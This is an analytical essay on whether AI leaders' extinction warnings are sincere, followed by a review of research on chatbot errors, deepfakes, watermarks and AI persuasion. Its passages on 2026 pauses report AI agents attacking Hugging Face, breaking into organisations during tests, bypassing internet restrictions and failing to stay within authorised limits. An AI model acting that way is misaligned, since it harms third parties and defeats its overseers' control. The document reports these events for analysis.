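Alexander's oldest evidence is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when Dario Amodei was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei, a graduate student named Jacob Steinhardt, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, met two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on making superintelligence safe. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person predicting that AI would cause human extinction. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript.

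In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei took the subject seriously but spent much of the meeting doubting Yudkowsky's scenarios. Yudkowsky described an AI that pleases people by making them smile and then, once powerful enough, covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail because they misunderstood how the world works. He and Steinhardt also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions. Amodei did agree that an error in a system that rewrites itself could change its purpose.

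So Alexander overstates his case when he calls the warnings exactly the same. The transcript shows that Amodei cared about the danger eight years before he had a company, but was less alarmed then than he is now. He grew more alarmed as his career in the industry grew, and the transcript can't show whether that was because of what he saw in the laboratory or what he stood to gain.

By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and his views were closer to his present ones. Alexander quotes a podcast from that July in which Amodei described a two-person safety team, himself and Paul Christiano, and hoped that the organisations working on AGI could learn to cooperate. Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how the company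 would raise more money and win. Amodei's September 2026 essay sets out a similar plan to Hedley's. Alberto's summary in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists outside evaluators first, then coordination among laboratories in democracies, and finally some coordination with other countries, including China.

Sam Altman's early warnings were much blunter. *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, February 2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine might wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal, because it could use the resources they were using. In the second post, reproduced in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he asked governments to regulate such systems, in America through a new agency. Companies would periodically show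 regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network and have a person approve each round of self-improvement.

Altman proposed rules for AI in 2015, before OpenAI was founded that December, so he at least did not invent his 2023 request for a licensing agency for the company's benefit. But the 2015 proposals also included "lots of funding" for groups that obeyed the rules, especially those doing safety research, and within a year he had co-founded a laboratory that fitted that description. In June 2015 he said publicly that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark sounds like a joke, but he went on to run an AI company while warning about the technology's dangers.

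DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave an interview about the risks of AI in 2011, when the company was a year old and Google had not yet bought it, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Legg said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google later paid about $500 million for DeepMind and agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board, according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*.

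These documents rule out the simplest version of the charge, that executives made up the danger around 2023 to sell chatbots. They are weaker evidence of what these people believe today, after a decade in which some of them became billionaires.

### People with less to gain

Anyone can issue a warning, so economists put more trust in acts that require a sacrifice an insincere person wouldn't make, such as giving up a job or shares. Alexander's other main witnesses are researchers who made such a sacrifice or who never had a company to promote.

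He is wrong to say that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google for ten years before leaving in 2023. He was 75, so he gave up a salary but not the best years of his career, and he had no product to sell afterwards. Alexander quotes him as giving a 10 to 50 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no such job to resign from. His reputation rests on helping to invent deep learning, the method behind today's models, and he was warning that it could do catastrophic harm. He has since acquired a small interest in people staying worried. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit safety laboratory, with about $30 million from donors, and it would struggle to raise more if that worry faded.

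Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI withdrew the threat to former employees' shares weeks later, after reporters revealed it, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. He started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

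Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that month that he left before his shares vested, or became his to keep. Alexander guesses that he probably gave up millions of dollars, which is reasonable for a researcher at a company about to go public. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign. If the aim was to raise the share price, it is odd that Coxon gave up shares that would have gained value.

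Resignations are a biased sample, because researchers who leave out of fear are more likely to get on television than those who leave for a higher salary, so the views of those who stayed are also useful. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing required little sacrifice, though many of them probably held shares that an actual slowdown could make less valuable.

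### Executives who play the danger down

If frightening the public served the whole AI industry, the companies with the most money in it should have issued warnings too. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this idea in December 2024 by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He found that Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

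Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg said it was "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI with a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple, when asked about extinction, called for regulation but didn't say whether he thought extinction was a risk.

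Lovely also recounts a private 2014 meeting described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, so he invited Musk in the hope of getting him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg, at least, thought that talk of extinction was bad for business, and the meeting is better evidence than the interviews because he had no audience to reassure.

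The survey is strong evidence against an industry-wide plan, but it does not rule out self-interest at the specialist laboratories. A warning might help OpenAI or Anthropic, which were trying to persuade investors that their technology would change everything, and do nothing for Apple. Microsoft could even benefit from both approaches, reassuring its own customers while OpenAI, in which it had invested billions, attracted attention with its warnings. Lovely thought the founders had been sincere and had then toned down their language under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. The division between the specialist laboratories and the other companies partly lasted into 2026. Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all run frontier laboratories, backed Amodei's September essay.

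### When conduct did not match the warnings

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

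Anthropic withdrew the promise two months before announcing a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. Keeping the promise had required no sacrifice while dangerous models were years away. There is a reasonable argument for withdrawing it, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because one rival was sure to refuse.

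Altman's public views have changed with his circumstances. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said that "it's going to be great" and that he did not think everyone would go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he specified only one drawback, disruption to jobs. By late 2026 he was proposing limits on how capable superintelligence should become.

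A cynical explanation of this sequence is that fear helped a small non-profit attract donors and engineers, and optimism later helped a large company avoid regulation. A kinder explanation is that Altman relaxed when the models of 2023 and 2024 mostly followed instructions, then became worried again when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The hype claim doesn't fit either explanation well, because his public statements were most cheerful while OpenAI was raising billions from investors.

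Amodei has been steadier, though in October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on AI's possible benefits, partly in answer to his reputation as a doomer. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. The best example of Anthropic changing its emphasis for a different audience is its more recent handling of a training delay. Tech Trenches found that the company's prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month in training its next base model, listing it as a risk to shareholders in a section warning that safety measures could reduce revenue. Five weeks later, while the shares were on sale, Amodei announced the delay in an essay on responsible development.

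Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei called for a slowdown. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first call and two more models ten days before its share offering. The research group METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. METR thought much of the acceleration came from the help of AI itself, a process Amodei wants the law to restrain.

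But racing to build AI does not prove that a company disbelieves its own warnings. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks that a careful company at the frontier can make the others behave better, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". Suppose he believes that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if Anthropic stays out and 15 percent if it takes part and sets a good example. Then he should take part. But if an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry, and this adds 6 percentage points, the risk with Anthropic in the race is 21 percent and he should stay out. Nobody can measure either effect well, and thezvi, in his commentary on Amodei's second essay, thinks the tradeoff is a bad one.

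### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The companies did slow down several times in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

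OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access, and that the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

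No law required any of these decisions, but they differ in how much pressure the company was under, whether outsiders could check that it had done what it said, and how much it gave up.

| Decision | Pressure | Could outsiders check? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | High, after a public scandal | Hardly | Two weeks of some training |
| Anthropic's August pause | High, after break-ins | Hardly | Several weeks of some training |
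| OpenAI's September pause | High, after another escape | Hardly | Unknown |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Some, since the model had failed tests | Partly, because customers could see that it was not on sale | Sales of a planned product |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Lower, with no new incident according to Amodei | Partly, because the prospectus mentioned it | Part of its lead |

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably OpenAI's most expensive choice, but a company that cared only about money might have done the same, because releasing a product that exceeds its authority could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers.

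Anthropic's delay is the best test of sincerity because no accident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was using the time to strengthen its safeguards and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. The newsletter still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

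The cost is hard to estimate. If a six-week delay set all of Anthropic's growth back by six weeks, and revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, sales would be about 16 percent lower at any given time (1 − 1.47^(−6/13)), or $2.8 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because existing models stay on sale. Amodei also said in a footnote, reported in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

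Caution can also benefit a company. Amodei wrote in the same essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attracted customers. Because AI companies compete for a few thousand researchers, a reputation for caution may be worth a good deal of lost revenue. The delay is still some evidence of conviction, because a cynical company could have gained much of the same reputation by publishing an essay.

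### Why sincerity does not settle the charge

In October 2025 Sacks accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), who had long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking. His article, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator who is very worried about AI. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but said the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve. In his view, its work on AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

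Shapira's objection is about motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them while thinking they are being fair. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) demonstrated it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge would award. Students who learned their roles before reading the evidence made predictions that favoured their own side, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Among pairs who learned their roles first, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterwards.

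Amodei's belief that AI is terribly dangerous does not, on its own, justify running an AI company. He also has to believe that a company like his can make the danger small, and he wrote in November that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". If his interests have biased his judgement, they may well have made him too optimistic about safety, in which case the danger would be greater than he says.

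Hiring practices make agreement within the companies weaker evidence that the warnings are true. Legg told TIME that he often talked to applicants about how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. Anthropic's reputation for caution attracts applicants. A laboratory that recruits in these ways will be full of sincere believers whether or not they are right.

The early witnesses also knew one another. Altman thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, for reading drafts of his 2015 posts, especially Amodei. Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the institute that became MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation Karnofsky ran, gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation disclosed in its grant notice that Amodei and Christiano advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's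 president.

Friends who agree can all be right, but their opinions should not be counted as independent. If n people's estimates vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For ten people with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8. Hinton and Bengio add more than another member of the circle would, because they became known through academic research and began warning publicly much later than the circle did. The large survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites also adds more.

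Alexander's argument therefore works well against the claim that there was a plot. It is hard to believe that Amodei, Legg and the young Altman spent years pretending to be frightened in case they later had something to sell. But a critic can accept this and keep most of the charge. The warnings can help a company without anyone planning it if investors favour frightened founders who build over those who refuse to, or if the company publicises its leader's warnings when they help it and drops his promises when keeping them would hurt it. Hedley and Brockman worked for the same company, where Hedley was trying to prevent an arms race while Brockman asked how to win one.

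The charge is harder to test if it allows that executives may believe their own warnings. Critics can then no longer cite an executive's hypocrisy as proof, because a company could benefit just as much from sincere warnings. They have to show the benefit itself, in sales, in laws that keep competitors out, or in attention diverted from other harms.

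## How generated content comes to be taken for truth

Critics of the extinction warnings want more attention paid to generated content that people mistake for truth. This can happen by accident, when a chatbot gives a false answer and the user believes it, or deliberately, when someone uses a model to write propaganda, clone a voice or fake a video. Laws against fraud and propaganda would do little to prevent the accidental cases, because nobody has to lie for them to happen.

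### Why language models make things up

A developer first trains a language model to produce text that resembles an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage leads to false statements even if every document is true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from countless examples, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. If the date appears at most once in the documents, a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

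They prove this by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones when the test contains equal numbers of each. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from two corrections that are usually small, the result is:

- share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

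A model that sorts 10 percent of the statements wrongly will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. For facts without a pattern, we should expect an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The birthday rule comes from an earlier theory by two of the same researchers, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory has no notion of truth. It treats a statement as a fact if it could appear in the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by producing a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not by repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Kalai and his co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that the documents are all true, but real documents contain errors, and models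 repeat them.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to give useful and truthful answers, which removes many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues blame the survival of the rest largely on the way developers test models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can answer 60 of its 100 questions reliably and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40:

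- if it guesses: 60 + (40 × 0.25) = 70 points, with 30 false answers
- if it answers "I don't know": 60 points, with no false answers

Guessing wins, as it would with any chance above zero. Even a random birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). The guessing model now loses 90 points for its 30 false answers and finishes with −20, while the cautious one still has 60. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

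OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking that counted only right answers would put the older model first.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming tests that the whole industry uses is convenient for a developer, since each company decides what its own training rewards. The arithmetic proves that guessing raises scores on such tests, but not how many of the false answers people receive are due to the tests.

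### Why people believe the answers

False answers do more damage when they are hard to recognise. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. If well-written prose has a similar effect, it makes chatbots' answers more believable on every subject, including those on which the answers are poor.

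Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how accurate large language models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right. Tests that reward guessing therefore encourage false answers and also discourage the wording that would make readers check them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

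### How often assistants get the news wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out one of the largest audits of AI assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers took the questions from audiences' real searches and did not choose them to trick the assistants.

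Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. They called a problem "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

The most widely quoted result is that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. This does not mean that 45 percent were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, and included answers that gave no source or cited a page that didn't support the claim. Only 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy, and the four assistants were close together on this measure, at 18 to 22 percent. They differed much more on the others:

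| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Direct quotations (where used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 percent.

Many errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones from some broadcasters.

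The broadcasters had an interest in the result. They compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the report calls on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one over another, but not from judging all of them harshly. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own news stories where possible, an instruction ordinary users would rarely give.

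The EBU has not updated the figures. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), it said it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. But it was still citing the same results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 percent of people in a large international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

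Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent. The BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so the six-point fall could be due to chance, though the 14-point fall is unlikely to be. The second round also contained fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

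### What newer models have changed

Developers had replaced most of the models in the EBU study by late 2026. One earlier change, connecting chatbots to live web searches, had mixed results. The EBU report cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of questions about false news stories in August 2024. A year later they declined none, but they repeated false information nearly twice as often.

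Later results were better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected that premise, and on average the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories.

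NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It judged the search engines fairly leniently, counting a search as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page supported the false story, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" summaries gave useful context and links.

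Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test of more ordinary questions. From mid-July 2026, the fact-checking charity put 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions, but some answers used old information. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, a figure more than a year out of date.

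One of Gemini's mistakes would have been very hard for a reader to notice. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result included the arrivals of 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive complained that right and wrong answers came in the same confident tone.

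These audits used different questions and standards, so their percentages do not show a trend. They suggest that by 2026 chatbots were fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods but less reliable on facts that had recently changed. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, adds that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend support to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

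### Telling fakes from the real thing

Someone who wants to deceive can use the same models to produce convincing fakes. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, combined the results of 56 papers that tested how well people can tell generated material from real material. On average, people were right about 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent they would get by guessing if half the items were fake. They scored 52 percent for text, 53 for images, 57 for video and 62 for audio, and in every case the margin of error included 50 percent.

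People did slightly better in some later experiments. In a Microsoft study with about 12,500 participants, Roca and colleagues (2025) found that people identified 62 percent of images correctly. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners recognised a generated voice as artificial about 60 percent of the time. When they heard a real person's voice and its clone, they thought the two were the same person about 80 percent of the time, and a criminal imitating a relative on the telephone relies on that mistake.

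Generated text is at least as difficult to identify. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a model, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the person 73 percent of the time, which means they did worse than chance.

Even 62 percent accuracy is less useful than it seems, because most of what people see is real. Suppose 5 percent of the images in someone's feed are fake, and she judges both real and fake images correctly 62 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 images, she will correctly suspect 31 of the 50 fakes, but also 361 of the 950 real ones. Only about 8 percent of the images she distrusts will be fake. Telling people to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject a good deal of true information.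 Outside the laboratory, nobody tells them to look for fakes.

Asking a chatbot is not a dependable alternative. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims it was about to check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models identified a generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real, and Grok made the same mistake with a fake image of burning ambulances. Full Fact didn't report how many answers it examined, so the error rate is unknown. But these were breaking stories, for which people most need a reliable check.

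### Labels and provenance marks

If people cannot recognise generated content, publishers and platforms could label it. A label affects how much people trust a news report, but it may not make an argument less persuasive. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-generated arguments about public policy and found them about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. This difference may be reasonable, since readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it but have to take a news report largely on trust.

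A clear warning doesn't fully undo the effect of a fake video. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many of those who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake were still influenced by it when they judged the person's guilt.

Labels also depend on someone knowing which content AI generated. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attaches a digitally signed record of how a file was made. Anyone can check the signature, but a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a generated video with this record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would see it.

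A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described one for text. Before producing each token, the program uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves, and then favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. In ordinary text about half are green, so for a passage of T tokens with g green ones, the test is:

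- z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million passages. If someone rewrites the passage and only 110 green tokens remain, z falls to 1.4, which is too low to show that the passage was watermarked. A person running an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out. Such watermarks are therefore better at identifying content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin than at catching determined deceivers, and the absence of a watermark is no evidence that something is real.

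### How persuasive models are

A deceiver also needs to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments on whether AI can do this, covering 76,977 people and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

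A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points more than in a control group that had no such conversation. Telling it to provide facts and evidence increased the effect to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

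The changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 claims using an AI model that they had checked against professional fact-checkers, and 81 percent were rated accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, up from 5.6, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, up from 16 percent. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

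The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive.

A second project compared models with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The most successful persuaders could win £1,000.

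| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

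In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with a canvasser raised donations by about 7 pence, and talking with an AI raised them by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, though repeated conversations might do more.

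Many of the researchers worked at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Neither sells language models, so the findings warrant less skepticism than a developer's claims about its own product. However, the participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and conversations in the first experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to hold the attention of unpaid people for that long.

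### Being persuaded and being misled

Persuading people is different from misleading them. Ten true facts can change someone's mind about a housing policy, and a chatbot can leave someone believing that Francis is still pope without anyone trying to persuade them. The experiments measured opinions about policies, which usually have no correct answer, and did not test whether people went on to believe the false claims they had read.

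The closest evidence is how participants rated whoever they had talked to. In the 2026 project, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on the audience than on those who build and deploy the models. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

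Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Later research found that a model instructed to promote conspiracy theories can also persuade people to believe them.

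## How much harm AI misinformation has been shown to do

AI-generated misinformation can swing an election or empty a bank account only if people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those believers act differently because of it. Researchers are fairly good at counting how much of it people make. They know less about who sees it, and they can rarely show what anyone did as a result.

Misinformation can reach and convince many people but change few votes. Suppose a fake recording of a candidate reaches 100,000 voters, 42 percent believe it, and 2 percent of the believers change their vote. The recording would change 840 votes, or none if all the believers already disliked the candidate.

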